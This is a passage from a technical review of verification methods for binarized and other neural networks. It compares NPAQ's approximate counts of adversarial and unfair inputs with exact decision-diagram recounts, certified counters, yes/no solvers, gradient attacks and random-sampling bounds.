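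FairSquare's bounds are certain, unlike NPAQ's estimates, but Baluta and colleagues point out that there is no limit on how long the bounds may take to converge. FairSquare timed out on a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons, while NPAQ's networks had 66 inputs and up to 400 hidden neurons. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) samples from the population model instead. This gives up certainty, but the error probability is so small that it had essentially no effect on the results.

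Boetius and colleagues made the calculation much faster without losing certainty. Their algorithm, PV, divides the inputs into boxes and calculates bounds on the network's output in each one. If the bounds determine the decision for a whole box, PV adds the box's probability to the total for that decision. If they don't, PV splits the box and repeats the process. PV took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. The researchers also built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from more recent US census data. In this benchmark, PV must check demographic parity between groups for networks with increasing numbers of inputs.

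PV can't simply replace NPAQ, because PV's analysis assumes that a small change in a network's input causes only a small change in its output. Binarized neurons violate this assumption because their output jumps from −1 to +1 at a threshold.

### Certified shares for real-valued networks

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, is the most similar to NPAQ. Both compare pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and give all inputs the same weight, but FairQuant works on networks with real-valued weights. It calculates bounds on the network's output for a whole block of inputs, once for each of the attribute's two values. If both outputs are certain to be on the same side of the decision threshold, every pair in the block is fair, and if they are certain to be on opposite sides, every pair is unfair. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the block in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

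In the hiring example, the bounds for all 30 pairs together are inconclusive. After splitting by interview score, FairQuant certifies the 12 pairs (40%) with scores of 4 or 5. After another split, it certifies the 6 pairs (20%) with a score of 3. The 6 pairs that receive different decisions are among the remaining 12.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on 12 networks that others had trained on the Adult data, with 10 to 200 hidden neurons, and changed the sex in each record. FairQuant certified between 19.12% and 91.13% of inputs as fair and none as unfair, and left the rest undecided. The slowest network took 8 minutes. An earlier verifier, Fairify, certified less than 1% of inputs for each network in about half an hour.

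These percentages are lower bounds, so they are not directly comparable with NPAQ's agreement shares for sex, which range from 74.94% to 89.17%. The network with 19.12% could have a true agreement of 30% or 95%. Once a block has been through at least 15 splits, FairQuant stops splitting it if a random test finds an unfair pair, and treats the whole block as undecided even if nearly all of its pairs are fair. NPAQ's estimate can be wrong in either direction, but the totals near 100% suggest that it is usually close. FairQuant's figure can be far too low, but it is certain, so it is more useful for proving that a network meets a minimum standard.

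FairQuant decided every input on a third dataset, Compas, which concerns the risk of reoffending. It certified 97.27% to 98.23% of inputs as fair when race changed and proved the rest unfair. The published figures are consistent with a region of only 625 pairs, since the 17 unfair pairs in one network are 2.72% of 625 and the 11 in another are 1.76%. One could check a region that small by running the network on every pair.

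A high share of fair pairs can also mean a network has learned very little. A network that predicts a low income for everyone has perfect agreement and is right for about three quarters of the Adult data. On a dataset of German loan applicants, FairQuant certified 99.80% of inputs for a network that was 69.33% accurate, slightly less than the 70% it would get by always predicting good credit. Baluta and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their income networks, so ARCH1's high agreement could come from treating people alike or from giving most of them the same prediction.

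## Exact recounts with decision diagrams

The totals near 100% compare NPAQ's fairness estimates with one another, but measuring an estimate's error requires an exact count. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang and four co-authors, 2021) introduced a tool of the same name that produces exact counts for some BNNs of about the size NPAQ handles. It converts a network and a set of images into binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs on which a computer can count images without listing them. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extended the tool into BNNQuanalyst and repeated the comparison with NPAQ on three times as many images.

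### Counting on a graph

Each node of a BDD tests one true/false variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 1 and one for 0. Evaluating the function means starting at the top node and following the edges that match the variables' values down to a leaf marked 1 or 0. Identical parts appear only once, which keeps the graph small.

The neuron v₁ in the three-input example outputs 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. Its BDD has four nodes:

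- A tests x₁ and leads to B if x₁ is 1 and to C if it is 0.
- B tests x₂. If x₂ is 1, two bits are already 1 and the path ends at leaf 1. Otherwise it goes on to D.
- C tests x₂. If x₂ is 0, two bits are already 0 and the path ends at leaf 0. Otherwise it goes on to D.
- D tests x₃ and leads to the leaf with the same value.

Counting proceeds from the bottom of the diagram up. D accepts one of the two values of x₃. B accepts three of the four settings of x₂ and x₃, two through leaf 1 and one through D. C accepts one of the four. A therefore accepts 3 + 1 = 4 of the 8 inputs. The amount of computation depends on the number of nodes, not the number of inputs.

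The same pattern works for any "at least k of n bits" constraint, because each node only needs to represent the number of 1s and 0s read so far. The diagram takes k × (n − k + 1) nodes. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs 2,550 nodes, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations. The images within four flips of a 100-pixel picture are those that match it in at least 96 pixels, so 480 nodes describe all 4,087,976 of them.

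### One diagram per class

*BDD4BNN* builds the diagrams for a whole network layer by layer:

1. Build the BDD for the images within the chosen distance.
2. Build a BDD for each neuron in the first hidden layer, and attach a new variable that is 1 exactly when the neuron outputs +1. Join all of these to the image BDD with AND. The result contains every image together with the hidden-layer outputs it produces.
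3. Remove the pixel variables from a copy of this diagram. What remains is the set of output patterns that at least one of the images produces, and the next layer only has to handle those.
4. Repeat for each hidden layer, then eliminate the variables between layers, so that one diagram links each image to the outputs of the last hidden layer.
5. For each of the ten classes, build the nine comparisons in which that class has to win, join them with AND and connect them to the images. If two scores tie, the lower-numbered class wins.

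This produces ten BDDs over the pixels, one per class, and every image in the region satisfies exactly one of them. The number of adversarial inputs is the size of the region minus the count for the reference class.

The third step makes the method practical. When Zhang and colleagues disabled it, BNNQuanalyst ran out of time or memory on two networks even at distance 2. With the step enabled and one worker thread, the same tasks took 0.4 and 1.7 seconds.

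They also tried combining the two approaches. Converting NPAQ's formula into a BDD did not succeed within eight hours in any of 12 cases. They also turned the finished BDD into a formula and gave it to NPAQ's approximate counter. This was faster than NPAQ in a few of the smallest cases, but the formulae grew to as many as 68 million clauses and the counter then ran out of time. The speed therefore comes from building the diagram directly from the network's layers rather than from NPAQ's clauses.

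### The 2021 comparison with NPAQ

The comparison in *BDD4BNN* used four networks that its researchers had trained on NPAQ's training platform. P7, P8 and P9 have the same shapes as ARCH1, ARCH2 and ARCH3. P11 takes full 28 × 28 images and has four hidden layers, of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons. Testing ten images, one per digit, at distances of 2, 3 and 4 gave 120 tasks across the four networks. The exact tool finished all of them, and NPAQ finished 115 at its default settings with eight hours per task.

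These are the average numbers of adversarial inputs over the images that NPAQ finished, with NPAQ's estimate first and the exact count second:

| Network | Within 2 flips | Within 3 flips | Within 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7 | 875 / 1,806 | 39,587 / 65,054 | 1,023,798 / 1,501,691 |
| P8 | 1,601 / 2,261 | 66,562 / 64,372 | 1,636,070 / 1,829,103 |
| P9 | 1,214 / 1,406 | 51,464 / 42,901 | 1,316,181 / 3,968,609 |
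| P11 | 12,083 / 28,736 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The exact tool was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ. Of the 115 estimates, 89 (77.4%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. According to the paper, 19 of the others were too high and 7 too low, and 77.4% is less than the promised 80%.

That shortfall alone proves little, since a counter that landed within the factor exactly 80% of the time would have 89 or fewer successes in 115 attempts about 28% of the time. The size of the errors is harder to accept, because 26 of the 115 estimates missed by more than a factor of 1.8. In the fairness results, three separate counts added up to within about 3% of the right total, and in older tests of the counter the typical error was a few percent.

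### Two definitions of an error

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference label. *BDD4BNN* uses the true label, but Zhang and colleagues switched to the class that the network predicts for the unflipped image. They state that NPAQ does the same, which resolves an ambiguity in the NPAQ paper. The choice matters for the 14 of 40 original images in the 2021 comparison that the networks misclassified before any flips.

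The appendix of *BDD4BNN* gives the full class counts for P8 and P11, so one can recount those two networks under NPAQ's definition. It doesn't list the predicted class for each misclassified original, but the most common wrong class among the original's neighbours is a reasonable guess, and for P8 that class is the same at all three distances.

| Network, distance | NPAQ's estimate | Exact, against the true label | Exact, against the network's own label |
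|---|---|---|---|
| P8, 2 | 1,601 | 2,261 | 1,531 |
| P8, 3 | 66,562 | 64,372 | 65,168 |
| P8, 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,829,103 | 1,603,318 |
| P11, 2 | 12,083 | 28,736 | 11,839 |

With the matching definition, NPAQ's averages are 2% to 5% too high. For P11, using the true label gives more than twice NPAQ's figure, almost entirely because of one picture of a 5 that the network reads as a 3. The appendix does not give the class counts for P7, but misclassification probably also explains the gap between 875 and 1,806, since P7 misclassifies four of its ten originals.

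The recount also suggests that the reported 19 overestimates and 7 underestimates are the wrong way round. Under NPAQ's definition, its estimates should be far below the true-label counts for P8's images of a 1 and a 5 at all three distances, and for P11's image of a 5 at distance 2. That makes seven underestimates, and P7 adds at least one more, because its average at distance 2 would be at least 1,003 if every estimate were within the factor. The paper calculates its error rate as the exact count minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. This is positive when NPAQ's estimate is too low, so someone may have mistaken the large positive errors for overestimates.

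Zhang and colleagues' 2023 recount confirms the explanation. They used 30 images and the networks P7, P8, P9 and P12. P12 is new, reads full-size images and has four hidden layers of 50 neurons. NPAQ finished 294 of the 360 tasks in the time limit, and all 294 estimates were within 20% of the exact count. NPAQ's guarantee allows estimates to be up to 44% too low or 80% too high, and up to a fifth of them to fall outside that range.

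The averages were even closer. For P7 at distance 2, NPAQ's average was 887 and the exact average was 882. The largest gap was for P12 at distance 2. On the 16 images that NPAQ finished, its average was 4,032 and the exact average was 3,756, an error of 7.35%.

All ten nonzero averages were too high, by 3% on average, as were the four in the recount above. In the NPAQ paper's reruns of three fairness formulae, the default tolerance also gave the highest count each time. The estimates seem to have a small upward bias, though the rows share images and aren't independent. The two tools may treat ties between classes differently or round the neurons' thresholds differently. Either difference might explain a few percent, but neither paper examines these possibilities. The bias is too small to affect any of NPAQ's conclusions.

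These results support some of NPAQ's robustness comparisons more strongly than its guarantee does. In the table of plain and adversarially trained networks, the smallest gap between a plain network and an adversarially trained one is about 7%. On the three 100-pixel networks in the 2023 recount, NPAQ's averages at distance 2 were 0.6% to 2.6% too high. If the errors on the original networks were similar, all 16 orderings in that table reflect real differences between those networks on those 30 images.

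The 66 tasks that NPAQ didn't finish could have had larger errors. All but two of them belong to P12, the large network, so the recount is nearly complete for the small networks but much less complete for P12.

### An average that cannot be right

The exact figure for P9 at distance 4 in the 2021 table is wrong. The table lists an average of 3,968,609 adversarial inputs, or 97.08% of the region, but the same network's share at distance 3 is 25.73%.

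The paper's own table of safe distances rules out the figure. For four of the ten images (the 2, 4, 6 and 7), at most 3% of the pictures within four flips are misclassified. NPAQ timed out on one image, so the average covers nine. Even if the network misclassified every picture around the other images, the average couldn't exceed 68%.

The entry is the same in the preprint and in Zhang and co-authors' published version. The 2023 paper has 869,715 for P9 at distance 4, which is 21.3% of the region and close to NPAQ's 898,528. That count uses a different set of images and the other reference label, so it isn't strictly a correction, but it suggests that the true figure was far below 97%. Because the entry is bad, the largest error in the 2021 table, where the exact count is three times NPAQ's estimate, should be ignored.

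### Where the wrong answers go

NPAQ's robustness counts combine all wrong answers. The ten diagrams separate them by class without extra computation, while NPAQ would need a new formula and a new count for each class. This matters if some mistakes are worse than others. *BDD4BNN* gives the example that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, while mistaking a tree for a car may not be.

In these networks, the errors around an image tend to go to one or two classes. Of the 5,051 pictures within two flips of the test image of a 5, P8 labels 4,721 as 3, 293 as 5 and 37 as 8. When P11 misclassifies a picture within four flips of its image of a 1, it always labels it as 2. In the 2023 experiments, P9's errors around the 0 go mostly to 2, those around the 5 and the 9 mostly to 4, and those around the 8 mostly to 1. P12's errors within four flips of any of the ten images go only to 3, 4 and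 9.

A count of zero for class t proves that no change to the image within the region can push the network into that class, which Zhang and colleagues call t-target robustness. A network can fail the ordinary robustness test and still be t-target robust for the classes that matter most.

Exact counts also detect very rare errors. In one test, *BDD4BNN* let the 28 pixels in the top row of a full-size image take any values and kept the rest fixed, which gives 268,435,456 images. For the image of a 7, P11 labelled 268,435,346 of them as 7 and the other 110 as 8, an error rate of about one in 2.4 million.

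The diagrams can also explain decisions. For P12's image of a 0, Zhang and colleagues found that the network outputs 0 for every setting of the 28 pixels in the top row, so that row has no influence on the decision.

### The largest safe distance

Both papers also work in the other direction and find the largest distance at which the share of misclassified pictures stays within a chosen limit. The tool starts with all pictures within three flips. If the share is too high, it intersects the existing diagrams with a smaller region, which takes little time. If the share is acceptable, it adds the pictures with exactly four flips, then those with exactly five, and so on, until the share exceeds the limit.

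These are the 2023 results for P9 and P12, with the threshold at 0% and at 3%:

| Image | P9, 0% | P9, 3% | P12, 0% | P12, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

No entry exceeds 6, so the search probably stopped there, and a 6 is best read as "at least 6". P9's entry of 5 for the image of a 1 is also a lower bound, because the computer ran out of memory.

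A yes/no verifier can fill in the 0% columns by checking one distance after another. The 3% columns need counts, and they sometimes differ greatly from the 0% columns. On P12, the images of a 2 and a 7 both have adversarial inputs within three flips, but the share of misclassified images stays at or below 3% out to at least six flips around the 2 and passes 3% within two flips around the 7.

On P9, the safe distance is often the same at both thresholds. Six of the ten images have a safe distance of 0 when no errors are allowed, so flipping a single pixel can change the label. For five of those six, it is still 0 at the 3% threshold, so at least four of the 100 possible single-pixel flips change the label.

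P12 looks far more robust than P9, but its images have nearly eight times as many pixels. Flipping six pixels out of 784 changes an image much less than flipping six out of 100, so comparing the two columns at the same number of flips overstates P12's relative robustness.

### Where the diagrams run out

The diagrams grow quickly with distance. For P7, the diagram for the reference class had about 2,000 nodes at distance 2, 43,000 at distance 3 and 625,000 at distance 4. On a single core, the average time per image rose from 0.8 seconds to 22 and then 707. NPAQ's time on the same tasks rose by a smaller factor, from 317 seconds to 1,143 and then 4,090. The exact tool was about 400 times faster than NPAQ at distance 2, but only about 6 times faster at distance 4.

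At distance 5, BNNQuanalyst on one core took an average of 17,156 seconds for the eight P7 images it finished. NPAQ would have taken about 15,000 seconds if its time had kept growing at the same rate, so BNNQuanalyst is probably no longer faster on one core at that distance. With 39 worker threads, BNNQuanalyst was 106 to 684 times faster than NPAQ at distances 2 to 4, but much of that advantage comes from the extra cores, since NPAQ's counter uses only one.

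Failures also become more common as the distance grows. The 2021 tool, with 128 GB of memory, finished all 80 of its encoding tasks at distance 4, 75 at distance 5 and 48 at distance 6. The 2023 tool ran on a larger set of networks with 256 GB of memory and 39 threads, and finished 119 of 120 tasks at distance 4 and 95 at distance 5. The width of the layers matters more than their number. P12, with four hidden layers of 50, took 272 seconds at distance 5, while a network with the same number of inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 took 5,702 seconds on the two images that the tool finished. Neither paper includes a network as wide as ARCH4, whose formulae caused most of NPAQ's timeouts.

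Decision diagrams need small input regions. When the region included every possible input, BNNQuanalyst could encode only networks with at most 36 input bits. The 36-bit network had 25 hidden neurons and needed diagrams with 153 million nodes. The tool ran out of time on a network with 64 input bits and only ten hidden neurons. NPAQ's trojan formulae cover 2⁹⁶ images and its fairness formulae cover 66-bit records, so the diagrams probably can't check either. The two papers recount only robustness. For fairness, the totals near 100% are still the best evidence of NPAQ's accuracy, and the trojan shares have no comparable check.

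A computer can run a 100-pixel network on every image within four pixel flips of an input, so the diagrams are most useful for larger images. A 784-pixel image has 15.7 billion neighbours within four flips, and BNNQuanalyst counted P12's errors among them in an average of 74 seconds per image on one core.

Even so, BNNQuanalyst builds its diagrams much faster than an older method, which treated the network as a black box and learned its diagram by repeatedly using a SAT solver to check the current guess. On a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, with a picture of a smiling face as the input, the older method took about seven hours at distance 5, while BNNQuanalyst took 0.09 seconds.

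### Approximate counts with certificates

Both recounts use new networks, so neither paper checks the numbers that Baluta and colleagues published. Yang and colleagues used the original 960 robustness formulae, which cover networks with up to 53,010 parameters, but they don't break their results down by network shape.

Their counts are approximate, like NPAQ's, but each comes with a certificate. The certificate records how many random parity constraints the counter used and which solutions it found in the chosen cell. It is easy to check that each one is a solution. Showing that the cell contains no others is harder and takes a proof, which a formally verified program checks line by line. The certificate rules out mistakes in the solver's reasoning, but the guarantee still assumes that the parity constraints were chosen at random.

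Within 5,000 seconds, the new counter counted 832 of the 960 formulae, and the checker confirmed 827 of those counts. The earlier certified method, which uses the clause translation, counted 663 formulae but could certify only 41. Its certificates must record a value for every variable in each solution, and the translation adds hundreds of thousands of variables. Keeping each neuron as a single constraint avoids adding them.

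The new method was 218 times faster on average on the formulae that both methods certified, of which there are at most 41. Much of the speedup comes from smaller certificates. The improvement in counting alone is more modest, as the same approach without certificates finished 868 formulae, compared with 770 for the standard version of ApproxMC.

Checking the certificates during development exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output was 0, the solver rewrote the neuron's constraint with its inputs negated but didn't update its record of how each input affected the running total, so it sometimes drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues write that the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. It was in newly written code, so it didn't affect NPAQ.

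Yang and colleagues also ran Ganak, an exact counter for ordinary formulae, which finished 424 (44%) of NPAQ's 960 robustness formulae, each in under an hour and a half. They report how many formulae each program finished and how long it took, but not the counts, so one can't yet compare them with the published averages. Researchers have also begun to build exact counters that produce certificates, and the formulae Ganak finished would be a natural place to try one.

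## The same questions put to yes/no solvers, gradient attacks and random sampling

NPAQ usually needed minutes or hours for a count, and for 31 formulae a whole day was not enough. Whether that effort pays depends on what quicker methods return for the same network and region. Take the 161,700 pictures that differ from a 10 × 10 digit in exactly three pixels, and suppose that a network misclassifies none of them, one of them, or one in ten:

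| Method | None | One of 161,700 | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no solver | a proof that none exists | the picture | one picture |
| Gradient attack | nothing | the picture, or nothing | usually a picture |
| 240 random pictures | no errors | almost certainly no errors | about 24 errors |
| Approximate counter | 0, proved | 1, exact | about 16,000, probably within a factor of 1.8 |

The counter's row has the most information, but a solver and a random sample together give nearly all of it.

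### Proofs of absence for larger networks

Jia and Rinard built EEV, a yes/no verifier whose solver keeps each neuron as a single constraint instead of translating it into clauses. Yang and colleagues ran that solver on NPAQ's 960 robustness formulae. It decided all of them in less than an hour total, taking about 3 seconds on average and 309 seconds on the slowest, while NPAQ was allowed up to 24 hours for each formula.

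EEV also handles much larger networks than NPAQ. On MNIST, the larger of its two convolutional designs has four convolutional layers and about 48,000 binary neurons, compared with 400 in ARCH4, and the smaller has two convolutional layers and about 4,800 neurons. Jia and Rinard let every pixel change at once, each by up to a fixed fraction of the full brightness range. They compared the solver with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and moves the image back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

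Verified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the solver proves that no picture in the region gets another label. Below, CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the last column follows from the three accuracies:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Seconds per image | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD broke |
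|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 0.016 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 49% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 0.112 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 34% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 0.015 | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 49% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 0.118 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 0.027 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 0.175 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 54% |
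| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 0.033 | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 0.178 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 69% |

The solver never ran out of time. On the small MNIST network with a perturbation limit of 0.3, it found that 27.9% of the test images are vulnerable, meaning the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies at least one image within that limit. The PGD attack succeeded on only 13.6%, which would suggest an accuracy of 81% when the true worst case is 66%.

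These times depend heavily on how Jia and Rinard trained the networks. They removed most of the weights and added a penalty that pushes each neuron's threshold towards values that make its output easy to predict. Without the penalty, the large MNIST network averaged 2,443 seconds per image, with a one-hour limit. The strongest penalty cut this to 0.005 seconds but lowered accuracy from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the time from 206 seconds to 0.009 and lowered accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17%. Someone who receives a finished network can't retrain it to make solving faster.

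*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies dense networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. The largest has hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, reads full-size greyscale MNIST digits and mislabels 2.32% of the test set. Kim and Luedtke limit the sum of the changes over all pixels, counting a change from black to white in one pixel as 1. For black-and-white images this sum is the Hamming distance, so their question is close to NPAQ's.

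The method works forward through the layers. It first finds neurons whose output can't change anywhere in the region and fixes them, then looks for pairs of neurons that can't take certain combinations of values. It passes these facts to a general-purpose optimizer, which either finds a misclassified picture or proves that there is none. Of 445 test problems, the optimizer solved 376 within an hour without this preparation and 431 with it, and the typical time fell from 212 seconds to 26.

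For the largest network, they could verify an average distance of 3.88 within the hour, compared with 0.64 for the older approach of solving one problem for each wrong class. For a network with two hidden layers of 100, both approaches averaged 7.23. These distances are lower bounds on the true safe distance, because the search also stops when time runs out, and each is an average over only ten images.

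### What a count would add to a verified network

If EEV verifies an image, the count of adversarial inputs is zero, so counting adds nothing. Counts would be useful for the vulnerable images, such as the 27.9% above, because verified accuracy treats them all as failures. Some may have a single misclassified input in the region, which only a deliberate attacker would find, while others may be misclassified under ordinary noise.

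A yes/no solver can also answer compound questions. Jia and Rinard combined their two MNIST networks into one system that rejects an input unless both networks agree, and asked whether any allowed change makes both give the same wrong answer. At 0.3, this was possible for 17.21% of the test images, compared with 33.58% for the small network alone and 22.41% for the large one. The single-network figures include images that the network gets wrong before any change. The average solving time was 0.003 seconds. A count would give the fraction of the region on which both networks agree on a wrong answer.

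Nobody has published counts for networks of this size. The regions are also far larger than NPAQ's robustness regions. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a grid and suggest a grid step of twice the allowed change, which leaves about two possible values per pixel. With 784 pixels, a region could have up to 2⁷⁸⁴ members. Decision diagrams could not cover such a region, but random sampling could still estimate the share of its members with a given property, unless that share is tiny.

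### Attacks that misjudge binarized networks

PGD did poorly in the table partly because a BNN has no useful gradient: a neuron's output is flat except for the jump at its threshold. Training and attack software substitutes the slope of a smoother function. Jia and Rinard tried several substitutes on the large CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and used each one for both training and attack:

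| Function that supplies the slope | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line cut off at −1 and +1 | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth S-shaped curve (tanh) | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| The same curve, steepness tuned to help the attack | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| As above, also training on images found by the solver | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

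The second network is slightly more robust than the third by accuracy under PGD, but the third has higher verified accuracy by more than five points. So an attack can rank two BNNs wrongly even when it uses the same settings for both. Attacks can also be weak on real-valued networks. Jia and Rinard quote results for the small MNIST design with real-valued weights, where PGD succeeded on only about a third of the images that an exact verifier could not prove robust at 0.3.

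Some attacks on BNNs don't use gradients. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) framed the search for a misclassified picture as an optimization problem over whole numbers. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the network and region grow. Their faster method, IProp, chooses a target for the last layer and works backwards, solving for one layer at a time. It compared well with the one-step gradient attack FGSM on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures. Kim and Luedtke note that IProp can find errors but can't prove that there are none.

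Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) use special hardware in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, but their method has the same limitation. They turn the search into minimizing a quadratic function of many bits, which suits an Ising machine, a device that settles into low-energy states. The machine often stops at a solution that breaks some of the constraints describing the network. They still apply the pixel changes from that solution and run the real network on the changed picture. If the label changes, the adversarial input is genuine. They project that the search would converge 178 times faster than on an ordinary processor. The design stores about 9.1 million bits of eight-bit coefficients, enough for roughly 1,070 variables if it keeps the full matrix, so the network must be small.

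### A high share and an easy attack

Even with a perfect attack, the share of misclassified inputs doesn't determine how easy it is to find one. For example, two hypothetical networks both correctly label a 100-pixel picture. Network A changes its label whenever one particular pixel flips. Network B changes its label only when at least three of 85 particular pixels flip, a condition that a single binarized neuron can test.

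| Region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| At most two flips (5,051 pictures) | 100 wrong (2.0%) | 0 wrong |
| Exactly three flips (161,700 pictures) | 4,851 wrong (3.0%) | 98,770 wrong (61.1%) |

Someone who can change one or two pixels can fool A but not B. If a faulty scanner flips three pixels at random, A is wrong 3% of the time and B 61% of the time. Ranking the networks by distance to the nearest error gives the opposite order from ranking them by share of errors. Which ranking matters depends on whether an attacker chooses the changes or they happen at random.

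A high share always makes an attack easy, because random guessing takes only 1/share attempts on average, but an attack can also be easy when the share is low. Suppose a third network errs only when all three flips fall within a certain group of ten pixels. This is true of 120 of the 161,700 pictures, or 0.07%, so random guessing would need about 1,350 attempts. An attacker who can see the class scores might need only about 100 runs, by flipping each pixel once, finding the ten that lower the correct class's score, and flipping three of those together. This may fail in a BNN, because a single flip often leaves every neuron's output unchanged.

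On NPAQ's test bed, an attacker can find an adversarial input whenever one exists just by trying all 5,050 ways to flip one or two of 100 pixels.

### PROVERO's comparison with gradient attacks

Baluta and colleagues did not compare any of NPAQ's counts with attacks on the same images. They used FGSM only to make training images for the defences, and Galloway and colleagues attacked other networks. We therefore can't tell from NPAQ's results how well its shares predict the success of an attack.

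*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by a team that included three of NPAQ's five authors, presents PROVERO. This tool runs a network on random inputs to decide whether the share of bad ones is below a chosen threshold, and it needs no access to the network's weights. To relate these shares to attacks, the paper defines an image's adversarial hardness as the largest perturbation at which PROVERO still certifies a very low share of adversarial inputs. The threshold was 0.1% with a margin of another 0.1 percentage points, so a certificate means, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.2% of the inputs within that perturbation are adversarial.

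The experiment used 38 networks, none of them binarized. Thirty-three were MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden units. The other five were ImageNet classifiers, such as VGG16 and ResNet50, with 15 to 50 million hidden units. For 25 images per network, the researchers measured the hardness and the smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded. The attacks were PGD, which limits the change to each pixel, and Carlini-Wagner, which limits the overall Euclidean distance.

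Images with a higher hardness usually needed a larger perturbation to break:

| Attack | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.858 | 0.581 (Inception-v3) | 0.985 (a six-layer MNIST network) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.844 | 0.386 (the largest convolutional MNIST network) | 0.987 (the same six-layer network) |

In the PROVERO paper, Baluta and colleagues report that every correlation is significant at the 1% level. With 25 images, that requires a correlation of about 0.5, so the correlation of 0.386 doesn't seem to qualify. The averages are high enough that this hardly matters.

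The correlations show that hardness and attack distance rank the images of one network in a similar order. Baluta and colleagues also suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but they did not test this directly. Two networks could each have a correlation of 0.9 and still differ in how far the attack distance falls below the hardness, as networks A and B above do.

The result also applies only loosely to NPAQ. Hardness is a distance at which errors become noticeable, while NPAQ computes its shares at a fixed distance. Attacks on ordinary networks also have good gradients to follow, so a strong relationship there may not hold for BNNs, where PGD missed between 30% and 66% of the vulnerable images in EEV's tests.

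PROVERO also gave answers where the yes/no verifier ERAN could not. ERAN uses approximate bounds, so it sometimes returns no verdict. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the perturbation exceeded 0.05, and it timed out on all the ImageNet networks. PROVERO decided more than 95% of cases, although it answers an easier question. Another test used a classifier trained with PixelDP, which guarantees that no adversarial input exists within a certain distance. At five times that distance, PROVERO certified that fewer than 1% of the inputs were adversarial.

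### How many random inputs an estimate needs

Random sampling can meet the same guarantee as NPAQ's default setting, a factor of 1.8 with 80% probability. Let s be the true share and draw N inputs at random from the region. The number of hits, H, has an average of Ns, and the estimated share is H/N. The estimate is within the factor when H lies between Ns/1.8 and 1.8Ns. The Chernoff bounds, standard limits on how far a sum of independent trials strays from its average, give

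Pr(H ≤ Ns/1.8) ≤ exp(−0.0988 · Ns) and Pr(H ≥ 1.8Ns) ≤ exp(−0.213 · Ns).

The constants are (1 − 1/1.8)²/2 and 0.8²/3. Allow each kind of failure a probability of 10%. The first then requires Ns ≥ ln 10 / 0.0988 = 23.3 and the second Ns ≥ ln 10 / 0.213 = 10.8, so 24 expected hits are enough for both. The sample size is therefore 24/s:

- a share of 10% needs 240 random inputs
- a share of 1% needs 2,400
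- a share of 0.15%, the lowest in NPAQ's trojan results, needs 16,000

The Chernoff bounds are conservative. An exact calculation for small shares shows that about six expected hits are enough for the guarantee, which would cut these numbers to a quarter.

Adding up 24/s over all 55 trojan shares s that NPAQ published gives about 84,000 random images. A computer can run networks of this size on that many images in seconds. Sampling would also have worked for the five trojan formulae that timed out, because a deeper network doesn't make sampling harder in the way it makes solving a formula harder.

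The required sample size depends on s, the unknown share being estimated. A stopping rule avoids this problem by drawing samples until the 24th hit and then estimating s as 24 divided by the number of draws. The same bounds show that this estimate has less than a 10% chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.8. The smaller the share, the more draws the rule typically needs. If the share is zero, the rule never stops, so in practice one also sets a maximum number of draws.

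Because PROVERO only has to decide which side of a threshold the share is on, it can begin with tests that need few samples and detect only a large difference from the threshold. It moves on to finer tests only if the earlier ones are inconclusive. With a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, a fixed sample would need more than 55 million inputs. If the true share is 30%, PROVERO stops after 4,246. But its margin is an absolute number of percentage points, while NPAQ's error is a factor. PROVERO would need a much smaller margin and many more samples to tell a share of 0.01% from one of 0.02%.

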